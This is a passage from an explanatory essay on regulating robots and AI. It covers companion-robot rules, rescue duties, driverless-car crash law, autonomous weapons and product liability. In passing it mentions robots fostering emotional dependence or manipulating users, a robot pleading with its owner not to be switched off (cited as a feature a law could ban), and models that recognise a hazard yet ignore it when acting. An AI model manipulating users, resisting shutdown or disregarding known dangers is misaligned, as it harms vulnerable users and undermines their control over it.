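| The robot keeps identifying itself as a robot while switched on | Whether the notice appears or plays | Whether a user with dementia takes it in |
| The user actively confirms before intimate physical contact | Whether a confirmation came before the movement | Which contact is intimate, and whether the user understood |
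| One press turns off emotional mode | Whether the switch works | Which behaviours belong to emotional mode |
| Each robot has a unique, tamper-proof code | Whether the code is present and resists alteration | Very little |
| The robot limits excessive emotional companionship | Hours of use or number of conversations | How much is excessive, and for whom |
| The robot does not induce emotional dependence | Whether it uses particular banned phrases | Whether the user is dependent, and whether the robot caused it |

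The drafters could shorten the right-hand column by defining terms. They could list the parts of the body that count as intimate, and specify that emotional mode includes crying or telling the user that the robot missed him. The definitions would be somewhat arbitrary, as they are in any rule, but a manufacturer could follow them.

"Excessive" is hard to reduce to a measurable limit. Two widowers might each talk to a robot for four hours a day. One has stopped answering his friends' calls, while the other had no friends left and has joined a lunch club because the robot persuaded him to. A two-hour cap would restrict both men equally, although the robot has probably harmed the first and helped the second. To tell the cases apart, someone has to ask how each man would be living without the robot. An AI model could try to work this out by tracking whom they see and how often they go out, but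 it would have to collect the kind of private information that the same standard is supposed to protect.

The switch has a different weakness, because it works only if somebody wants to press it. A man who depends on the robot is least likely to do so. If his daughter presses it for him, he may suddenly lose his only conversation partner. Constantly identifying the robot as a machine is more useful against deception than against attachment, since people can grow fond of something they know is a machine.

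Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. They know what engineers can build, but they may also hope to sell companionship, and they would be defining how much of it is too much. This is a more direct conflict of interest than a robot arm maker has over pain thresholds.

Other Chinese measures also mix requirements that an inspector can easily check with ones that are harder to check. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that the science ministry issued separate guidelines on robot research and development on 30 November. The guidelines call for easily identifiable markers on robots, but they also ask developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities to prevent "over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement", which an inspector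 cannot check just by looking.

Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes draft measures for AI companions without bodies, on which China's internet regulator consulted until 25 January 2026. Commentary on China's approach from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) shows how much fixed steps can cover. Providers would have to remind users to take breaks, let them leave as soon as they ask, and keep prepared replies for people in distress, all of which they could set up in advance. But providers would also have to intervene when users show "extreme emotions or addiction", so something has to recognise the addiction before the fixed response can begin.

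### Failing to help

The second half of Asimov's First Law concerns harm that a robot allows. A cap on force does not prevent such harm, because a robot that stays in its charger while a man chokes exerts no force on him.

Product law seldom requires anything more, because it deals mainly with dangers that products create. The maker of a toaster must keep it from starting a fire, but nobody expects the toaster to put out a fire that started elsewhere. The general law on rescue adds little. English law usually imposes no duty to save a stranger, except on people who created the danger, have a special relationship with the victim or have taken on responsibility for them. Germany and France do punish people who fail to help in an emergency when they could have done so without serious danger to themselves, but those laws address people, and fining a robot would serve little purpose.

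A company can still become responsible for rescue by selling it as a feature. If it advertises a robot that detects falls, customers can reasonably expect the robot to detect them and can complain of a defect if it doesn't. They can also complain if it drops someone partway through lifting her out of the bath. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A maker that advertises companionship and reminders takes on less responsibility than one that advertises protection, even if their robots have identical cameras.

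If a legislature required makers to build care robots that rescue people in emergencies, the robots' sensors would have to be on wherever an emergency might happen, so that the robots could notice it. The bathroom is an obvious place for a bad fall. The Chinese plan calls for automatic protection in private settings, and if this means the camera turns off at the bathroom door, the robot would not see a fall there. A microphone or a pressure sensor in the floor could detect some of the falls the camera misses.

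A robot required to help people in danger would have to distinguish a woman who has collapsed from one who is stretching or looking for an earring. If she has collapsed, it would have to help without making things worse, since pulling her to her feet could aggravate a broken hip. Unless the law limited this duty, a robot that can see the neighbour's garden from the kitchen window might have to watch it all day.

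Physical rescue can conflict with the contact limits. Holding up a woman who weighs 60 kg takes about 590 newtons. If two arms share the load equally, each exerts about 295 newtons, slightly more than the 280 in the earlier worked example for a brief blow to the chest. Catching her takes more force, because the arms have to stop her fall as well as bear her weight. A care robot would therefore need separate limits for lifting and catching. But if the law allowed extra force only during a fall, the robot would have a fraction of a second to tell a fall from someone sitting down heavily.

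A much narrower duty avoids most of these problems. The law could require a robot to ask a person on the floor whether she is all right, and to call for help if she doesn't answer within a minute. Some smartwatches already do something similar after a hard fall. The robot has to recognise a person on the floor, but it doesn't have to weigh one harm against another, and she can cancel a false alarm by speaking. This would prevent harm, because people who lie on the floor for hours can become dangerously dehydrated or cold. It would not save the choking man if help took ten minutes to arrive.

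### Bans, consent steps and restricted uses

Supporters of fixed limits can reply that a limit need not be a number. If legislators cannot measure a harm, they can ban the feature that causes it, require a person's consent first, or restrict where the robot can operate and whom it can serve.

Design bans work well when the harm comes from a feature that is easy to identify and can be removed with little loss. A law could forbid manufacturers from connecting care robots to door locks. An inspector could check this in minutes, and the ban would prevent the crudest way of keeping the woman indoors without requiring any robot to understand autonomy. A ban on robots that plead with their owners not to switch them off would be similarly simple.

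A man with advanced dementia who walks out at night in January may need a locked door. The law could allow the lock as an exception for a named resident after a clinician or a court has approved it. That way, someone who has examined him and can hear his family's objections judges the harm, and the robot only checks whether the approval is on file.

Consent steps suit intimate contact with competent adults. They give less protection to people who confirm everything out of habit, as most people do with cookie notices, and the least to people who are confused. Restricting use can protect both groups, for instance by allowing a companion robot only alongside regular human visits. But that rule could deny the robot to isolated people, who may have no visitors and the most to gain from it.

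Some harms come from how a robot does something useful, and bans are poorly suited to preventing them. Nobody would forbid a care robot to warn about ice, but the robot could nag the woman it cares for into staying at home. A cap of one warning per walk would prevent that, but it would also stop the robot from warning her if the path flooded after it had already warned her about ice.

A collision is over in milliseconds, so a contact limit has to work without human help. Dependence and lost independence build up over months, so a person has time to look into them. A law could require a nurse or social worker to see the resident alone every few months, ask whether she gets out as much as she wants, and go through the robot's settings with her. These visits could distinguish between the two widowers far better than a cap on hours. But they would require money and staff, and a shortage of carers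 is one of the main reasons for buying the robots.

No visitor is there to help on the morning when the woman is confused, or in the minute after she falls in the bathroom. A ban on certain actions does not help either, because it cannot make a robot notice that something is wrong. In those cases lawmakers must either rely on the robot to recognise harm or accept that it will sometimes do nothing while someone gets hurt.

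## Unavoidable crashes and the use of force in war

A care robot can usually find a response that hurts nobody, even if it is only a telephone call. A self-driving car may have no harmless option just before a crash, and armies buy weapons to do harm. Besides forbidding harm, the law must therefore specify which harm a car should accept when it cannot avoid all of them, and whom a weapon may attack.

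### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

In 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, asked fourteen experts, including philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, to draw up guidelines for automated driving. One member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, explained the guidelines in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

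The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules. Five of its ideas concern crashes that nobody can prevent any more:

- Human life comes before animals and property.
- Software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another, although programming cars in general to injure fewer people may be justifiable.
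- The people whose journey creates the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.
- A true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to standardise the answer in advance.

The ban on offsetting has roots in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would have used the passengers' deaths as a means of saving other people.

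Germany put some of these ideas into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act in July 2021. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

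### One crash under section 1e

Suppose a driverless shuttle with one passenger is travelling down a residential street at the 50 km/h limit. Two children run out from between parked vans, 10 metres ahead. The shuttle takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers 2.8 metres before the brakes act and would need another 12 metres to stop, so if it brakes in a straight line, it hits the children at about 32 km/h. It could also steer left into an empty van, or right onto the pavement, where a man in his eighties is walking.

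If hitting the van would only dent the van, section 1e gives a clear answer, and a designer could program it without any theory of harm. The answer becomes less clear as the details change:

| The situation | What section 1e settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the van damages only property | The shuttle should hit the van | Very little |
| Hitting the van will probably break the passenger's wrist | The children's lives rank above the wrist | How small a risk to life still outranks a near-certain injury |
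| Hitting the van might kill the passenger | The shuttle may not choose by age or sex | Whether a small risk to one life outweighs a larger risk to two |
| There is no van, only the children or the man | The shuttle may not prefer the children for being young | Whether two lives count for more than one |

Probability matters in nearly every real crash. Suppose hitting the van has a 1% chance of killing the passenger, and hitting the children has a 5% chance of killing each of them. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 if the shuttle hits the van and 0.1 if it hits the children. Most people would want the shuttle to hit the van, and the commission's remark about injuring fewer people supports that choice. But section 1e has no rule for comparing risks or numbers of people.

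The ban on using personal characteristics is hard to apply because it can direct a shuttle towards the person it is most likely to kill. Suppose the same blow would kill the old man 15% of the time because his bones are weaker. Software that accounts for this would calculate 0.15 expected deaths if the shuttle steers towards him and 0.1 if it brakes straight ahead, so it would brake. Software that ignores his age would assign him the same 5% risk as each child, calculate only 0.05 expected deaths on the pavement, and steer towards him. The commission's ban covers physical constitution as well as age, as iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, notes in its summary, so a strict reading would require the software to ignore his frailty. A looser reading that allowed age as evidence about injury, but not about the worth of a life, would avoid this result. However, it would also let software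 aim at whoever seems sturdiest, such as a cyclist wearing a helmet.

The commission's rule about uninvolved people would protect the man on the pavement without these calculations, because he has no part in the danger on the road. Legislators did not include that rule in section 1e.

Speed made more difference to this crash than any ranking of victims could. At 40 km/h the shuttle would have stopped in 9.9 metres, just short of the children. An operator who set a lower speed for streets lined with parked vans would seldom have to answer the questions in the rest of the table.

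### The careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not rank lives, animals and property. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law already uses the "careful and competent" benchmark for people.

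It is a legal standard, whereas Germany's priority for life over property is closer to a rule. It has the advantage of applying to the whole drive, not only the last second before a crash, but either approach could turn out to be better.

A human driver might need a full second to react. At 50 km/h she would travel almost 14 metres in that time and hit the children before she braked. The shuttle does better, hitting them at 32 km/h. But a careful driver might have noticed the vans, considered that children might be nearby and slowed to 30 km/h. She would then hit them at about 24 km/h despite her slower reactions. The shuttle therefore fails the benchmark if a careful driver would have slowed down like this, and people who drive on that street may disagree about whether she would.

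Another difficulty is whether to judge a vehicle by its average performance or by each mistake. A fleet could halve road deaths and still occasionally make a mistake no competent driver would make, such as driving into wet concrete.

The government began to settle such points on 17 June 2026, when it opened a consultation on a draft statement of safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026). It will use the final principles to decide which vehicles it can authorise for public roads. The full consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, covers both the behaviours of a careful and competent driver and safety outcomes, so officials are considering both ways of judging a vehicle. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* lists ten draft principles and gives 9 September as the closing date. Ministers announced in 2025 that they would allow pilots of driverless taxi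 and bus services from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

Officials can revise the principles as they learn how driverless cars fail, which is much easier than amending an Act, but engineers would still prefer a numerical standard.

### A formula for safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye proposed a formal model of safe driving as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They calculated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its fleet causes no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, and that it might have to start again after each software change.

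The *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) model turns common-sense rules of driving into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must give way even to some drivers who do not have priority, and must take care where it cannot see. It must also avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting from behind shows the method. Imagine the worst plausible case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time, and then brakes only gently. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

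*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind, *v*₂ the speed of the car in front and ρ the reaction time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* while it reacts and brakes at no less than *b* afterwards, and the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

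Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 90 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 12.75 metres while reacting and 84.5 while braking, and the front car covers 39.1 while braking. The safe gap is the difference, about 58 metres. If the rear car keeps this gap and responds properly when the gap shrinks, it cannot hit the car in front unless one of the assumptions is false.

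The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can reliably brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 30 metres. Larger gaps are safer, but they leave room for fewer cars on a motorway and encourage other drivers to cut in. Someone therefore has to decide how cautious a car should be, much as a committee decided how much a factory robot may hurt a worker. IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption a safety model needs but does not set their values.

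Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues proved that no collisions happen in the model if every road user follows the rules. As with the earlier proofs about a consequence engine, the theorem cannot guarantee that the car's sensors have detected what is in front of it.

RSS tries to prevent the shuttle's crash by requiring the shuttle to assume that someone might step out from behind the vans at some plausible speed, and to drive slowly enough to avoid hitting them. If the children run faster than the assumed speed, the shuttle hits them but is not responsible under RSS. RSS also would not require it to swerve into the empty van, because that would be another crash, whereas section 1e favours swerving. A formula for responsibility can prevent most of the situations in which a car would face a moral choice. It gives little help with the rest, because a crash that is not the car's fault can still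 be worse than another crash it could have chosen.

### Forty million answers to a rare question

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reported on a website that showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should kill. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

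Germany forbids a car to act on that preference, and its popularity alone is a poor reason to change the law. The survey is also a limited measure of public opinion, because the visitors who took it were volunteers and disproportionately young men.

Many engineers object that such dilemmas almost never happen. A real car can't predict that one path will kill exactly two people and the other exactly one. It has uncertain estimates and a fraction of a second to act, so braking in its lane is usually the best response. This is a good objection to designing cars around the survey, but the underlying question remains because ordinary driving also distributes risk. When a car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry, moving 20 centimetres closer to the cyclist makes the passenger slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Nobody will notice the difference on any one trip, but in a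 fleet that makes this choice a million times a day, the position its designers choose will eventually affect who is injured.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

On the road, everyone has the same claim not to be hit. In war, the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants deliberately, but the principle of *distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A weapon that chooses its own targets therefore has to tell the people it may kill from those it may not, and those people have good reason to deceive it.

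The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After someone switches the weapon on, it uses sensors to find anything that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The definition covers landmines and some ship defences that shoot down missiles, but not a drone that locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

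Armies mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually under human supervision and away from civilians, according to the ICRC (2026). A warship is a military objective *by nature*, so its status does not change from hour to hour. Many other things are military objectives only because of how someone is using them. A lorry carrying troops to the front is a lawful target, but it stops being one if it returns full of fleeing families.

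A person's legal status can change faster than a lorry's, since a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection within seconds. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while others treat it only as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier bending to lay down a rifle may look like one about to raise it. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell the weapons.

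The ICRC concludes that these assessments depend on context and that nobody can reduce them to numbers in a target profile. This is true of a profile made of shapes and heat signatures, but less certain for a weapon with a modern vision-language model, which can describe a man with his hands up without such a profile. Such a model could still make the law harder to satisfy in another way. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, and large neural networks are hard to understand, predict and explain. A model may also identify a danger when asked but ignore it when controlling a robot arm, as has happened with kitchen robots.

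### Why "excessive" has no number

An attack on a lawful target can still be illegal. *Proportionality*, as the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines it, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule allows some civilian deaths, but a commander must weigh them against military advantage, which is a quite different kind of thing.

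Suppose a strike on a rocket launcher would probably kill three civilians in the house next door. If the launcher is about to fire at a crowded town, many people would think the strike proportionate. If it has run out of rockets and its crew is retreating, three deaths look excessive. Any fixed limit on civilian deaths would either allow both strikes or forbid both, so it would give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

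Commanders do use numbers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike expected to kill about thirty or more civilians. This threshold determined only who had to approve a strike, and one expected to kill fewer civilians could still be unlawful.

A programmer might replace the fixed limit with an exchange rate that requires a certain amount of military advantage for each expected civilian death, much like the harm-aversion weight in the formula from Richens and colleagues. But military advantage has no unit. The value of a bridge depends on whether the enemy has another one, what the enemy plans to do and how the rest of the campaign is going. People would also have to agree on the rate, and a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague thought it unlikely that a human rights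 lawyer and an experienced combat commander would choose the same one. The committee relied instead on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", a standard similar to that of the careful and competent driver.

In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the munition and angle of attack that will kill the fewest bystanders, which software can already do. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth any of their lives. Progress in sensors and computing helps far more with the easy problem than with the hard one.

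### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor vetoes unlawful strikes in simulation, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could behave more ethically in war than people, though not perfectly. The human standard is low. A US Army survey in Iraq in 2006 found that about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or unnecessarily damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

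Arkin gave several reasons why a robot might behave better than a human soldier. It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it might report crimes that soldiers would cover up for one another.

Sharkey replied that a robot cannot apply the principle of distinction without a usable definition of a civilian, and the law defines civilians largely as people who are not combatants. He also doubted that robots had the common sense to understand a situation, such as recognising that children are carrying guns because someone forced them to. AI models have weakened his objection about recognising scenes more than his point about the hard proportionality problem.

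The philosopher Robert Sparrow focused on surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), which the ICRC cites. A machine that cannot recognise surrender may kill people the law protects, and if an army uses such machines in large numbers, there may be no survivors. An army could hand out devices that signal surrender by radio, but its enemies would have to carry them, trust them and still be able to press the button when wounded. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow also objected that killing someone by machine may fail to treat even an enemy as a person, a moral problem that better recognition would not solve.

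Arkin's case depends on what he compares the robot with. A soldier who steers an armed vehicle from a distant base is also out of danger and able to wait before firing, and software like Arkin's governor could veto that soldier's unlawful shots. This combination offers much of what Arkin hoped for while leaving the hard decision with a person. Its main weakness is that an enemy can jam the radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to let weapons finish an attack alone. A person can still choose a target, such as a tank, before the link fails. The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a weapon that only follows that chosen target, but includes one that must find new targets after losing contact.

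Nobody has shown on a battlefield that autonomous weapons break the law less often than soldiers do. The claim could prove true for some narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles over open sea, and false for searching houses.

### American policy and the Red Cross proposals

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

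"Appropriate" is a standard, like "excessive". It lets the Pentagon apply different levels of control to a missile defence and a hunting drone, but it gives outsiders little to check. The basic terms are also still in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions as the Pentagon pushed to put AI into more weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that a memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal.

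The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that a weapon's designer could follow without solving the general problem of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Countries that joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines have already accepted a similar ban. The paper also proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC separately supports a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

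These proposals replace a standard with rules, and like most rules, they would sometimes forbid too much. For example, they would forbid an autonomous weapon to fire at soldiers in an empty desert, where no civilian could be at risk. But the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to protected people, including the wounded and those trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. These concerns are good reasons to accept rules that are sometimes too strict.

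A weapon that attacks only tanks can still cause disproportionate harm to civilians, because a tank can park beside a block of flats. The ICRC holds that the person who activates the weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. A commander could do this for one hour over open steppe, but she could not foresee who will be standing beside each tank in a town over a whole day. She would then have to narrow the area, shorten the time or not use the weapon.

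### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. The July 2026 draft included provisions on human judgement and control and on testing in realistic conditions, as well as a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It did not ban targeting people. The drafters had also removed an earlier provision that limited targets to military objectives by nature, and the International Committee of the Red Cross asked them to restore it.

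The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributed the block on formal negotiations to Russia.

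The Russian argument is correct but incomplete. Distinction and proportionality apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will strike or when, and the existing rules do not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable. Most of the governments at the conference thought the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

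The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but not a treaty mandate. The Swiss president of the conference defended the decision as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. States will not decide whether the text should be binding until it has been drafted, as JURIST explains. The group could still add a ban on weapons that target people, but under the consensus rule the United States and Russia would each have to accept it.

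## Who answers for the harm, and by what test

Courts awarded damages for injuries from machines long before any machine could judge anything. The law they apply is still mainly about people and products, so a maker can be liable for an injury even if its robot never detected the person it hurt.

Suppose the care robot backs out of the kitchen with a tray, knocks over the woman in her eighties and breaks her hip. She could bring any of three kinds of claim, each requiring her to prove something different.

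### One fall and three claims

*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. She would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and injured her as a result. This claim concerns people's conduct, so if she sues the maker, the court will ask whether its engineers should have fitted a rear sensor or tested the robot in narrow hallways. If a care agency supplied the robot, the court may ask whether its staff set it up properly.

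She does not have to show that this exact accident was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords upheld his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a maker that cannot explain why its AI model sent the robot backwards could still have foreseen that a heavy robot in a hallway might knock someone down. Her main difficulty is that the company holds the evidence about its engineers' decisions. She would lose if the company had taken every reasonable precaution.

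Under *product liability*, the injured woman must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. In EU law a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, however careful its maker was. A broken rear sensor would be an easy case. If the sensor worked but the model misjudged which way she was walking, the court would have to decide how well the public is entitled to expect a home robot to predict an old woman's steps.

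*Strict liability* is liability without proof of fault. Product liability is one form of it, but a stricter form does not require a defect either. Under the stricter form, as the European Parliament noted in 2017, the victim has to prove only the damage and a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) gives the example of a tiger, whose keeper must pay for any harm it does if it gets loose. Legislators have to choose who pays. If they make owners liable and the woman owns the robot, she would have to claim from herself.

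| Claim | What she must prove | What the court examines |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company failed to take reasonable care, and this injured her | The conduct of the company and its staff |
| Product liability | The robot was defective, and the defect injured her | The safety of the robot |
| Strict liability without a defect | The robot injured her | Whether the robot caused the injury, and whom the legislature made liable |

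FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that a pending Arizona lawsuit pleads both strict product liability and negligence. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship Technologies over an accident in 2023, when she was 73. She alleges that one of its food delivery robots crossed in front of her, reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. The campus police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), describes her lying on the ground with lower back pain and records no crime.

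No court has yet ruled on her allegations. Neither claim requires her to show that the robot recognised her as a person. Starship gave police the robot's video, which may show whether it malfunctioned. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed by KYMA, said that Arizona law requires a human operator to monitor such robots remotely. The negligence claim may therefore depend partly on what that operator was doing.

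### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a robot supplied before then stays under the old rules. People can claim for only three types of damage:

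- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

The broken hip counts, and the woman can also claim for pain if her country's law allows it. If the fall left her too frightened to move around her home, she would need medical evidence of psychological damage to claim for that fear. An EU recital describes this as damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Ordinary distress would not be enough. Discrimination and invasions of privacy do not count by themselves either, though other laws may allow claims for them.

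Software counts as a product however the company supplies it, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a defective AI model made the robot unsafe, the woman could sue the robot's maker, the model's developer or both, and either could have to pay the full amount. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot company builds a model supplied that way into its product, the robot company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects.

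A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls, including updates and machine-learning algorithms. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The European Union says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

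A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the robot was defective. If weak security let someone reverse the robot's priorities, the manufacturer could still have to pay for all the harm the robot then did to the victim.

The directive also makes the woman's case easier to prove:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, in a form she can understand.
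2. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court presumes the same if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused her fall, or that the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries. Lacking a log that the law requires counts as a breach.
3. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the AI works.
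4. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The maker could still try the *development risk defence*, which requires proof that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. People can discover a defect without being able to explain it, so the defence does not succeed merely because developers cannot fully explain their neural networks. Researchers have already published evidence that models can recognise a hazard when asked and ignore it when controlling a robot, so a maker could hardly call that weakness undiscoverable.

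EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German, Slovak and Dutch parliaments were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn.

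Delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If the woman's country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, she may have to seek compensation from the state.

Some provisions will also differ between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". This could let more victims benefit from the presumptions, but courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it.

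### What happened to the 2017 proposals

The European Parliament feared in 2017 that existing liability rules would fail once robots made autonomous decisions, because victims might be unable to identify anyone who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. In the same resolution that assigned Asimov's laws to people, it asked the European Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would hold liable whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. It also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for victims of uninsured robots.

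It also proposed scaling liability to a robot's autonomy. The more a robot could learn or act independently, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer would be. This is hard to apply when a robot has several trainers. An AI company may have trained the robot's model on text and images, the robot's maker may have trained it on demonstrations, and the woman herself may have corrected it at home for a month. The proposal would also increase liability for autonomy that makes people safer, such as a robot's ability to stop on its own.

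The most controversial suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Companies are legal persons without minds, so the idea is not absurd. A robot with its own fund could pay a victim without anyone having to work out which engineer was at fault.

However, a robot has only the money that people give it, so a manufacturer could put very little into the fund and leave victims to sue a machine that cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would compensate victims just as well without creating a new kind of legal person. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personality, partly because they thought it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. The Parliament had itself accepted that, at least for the time being, responsibility "must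 lie with a human and not a robot".

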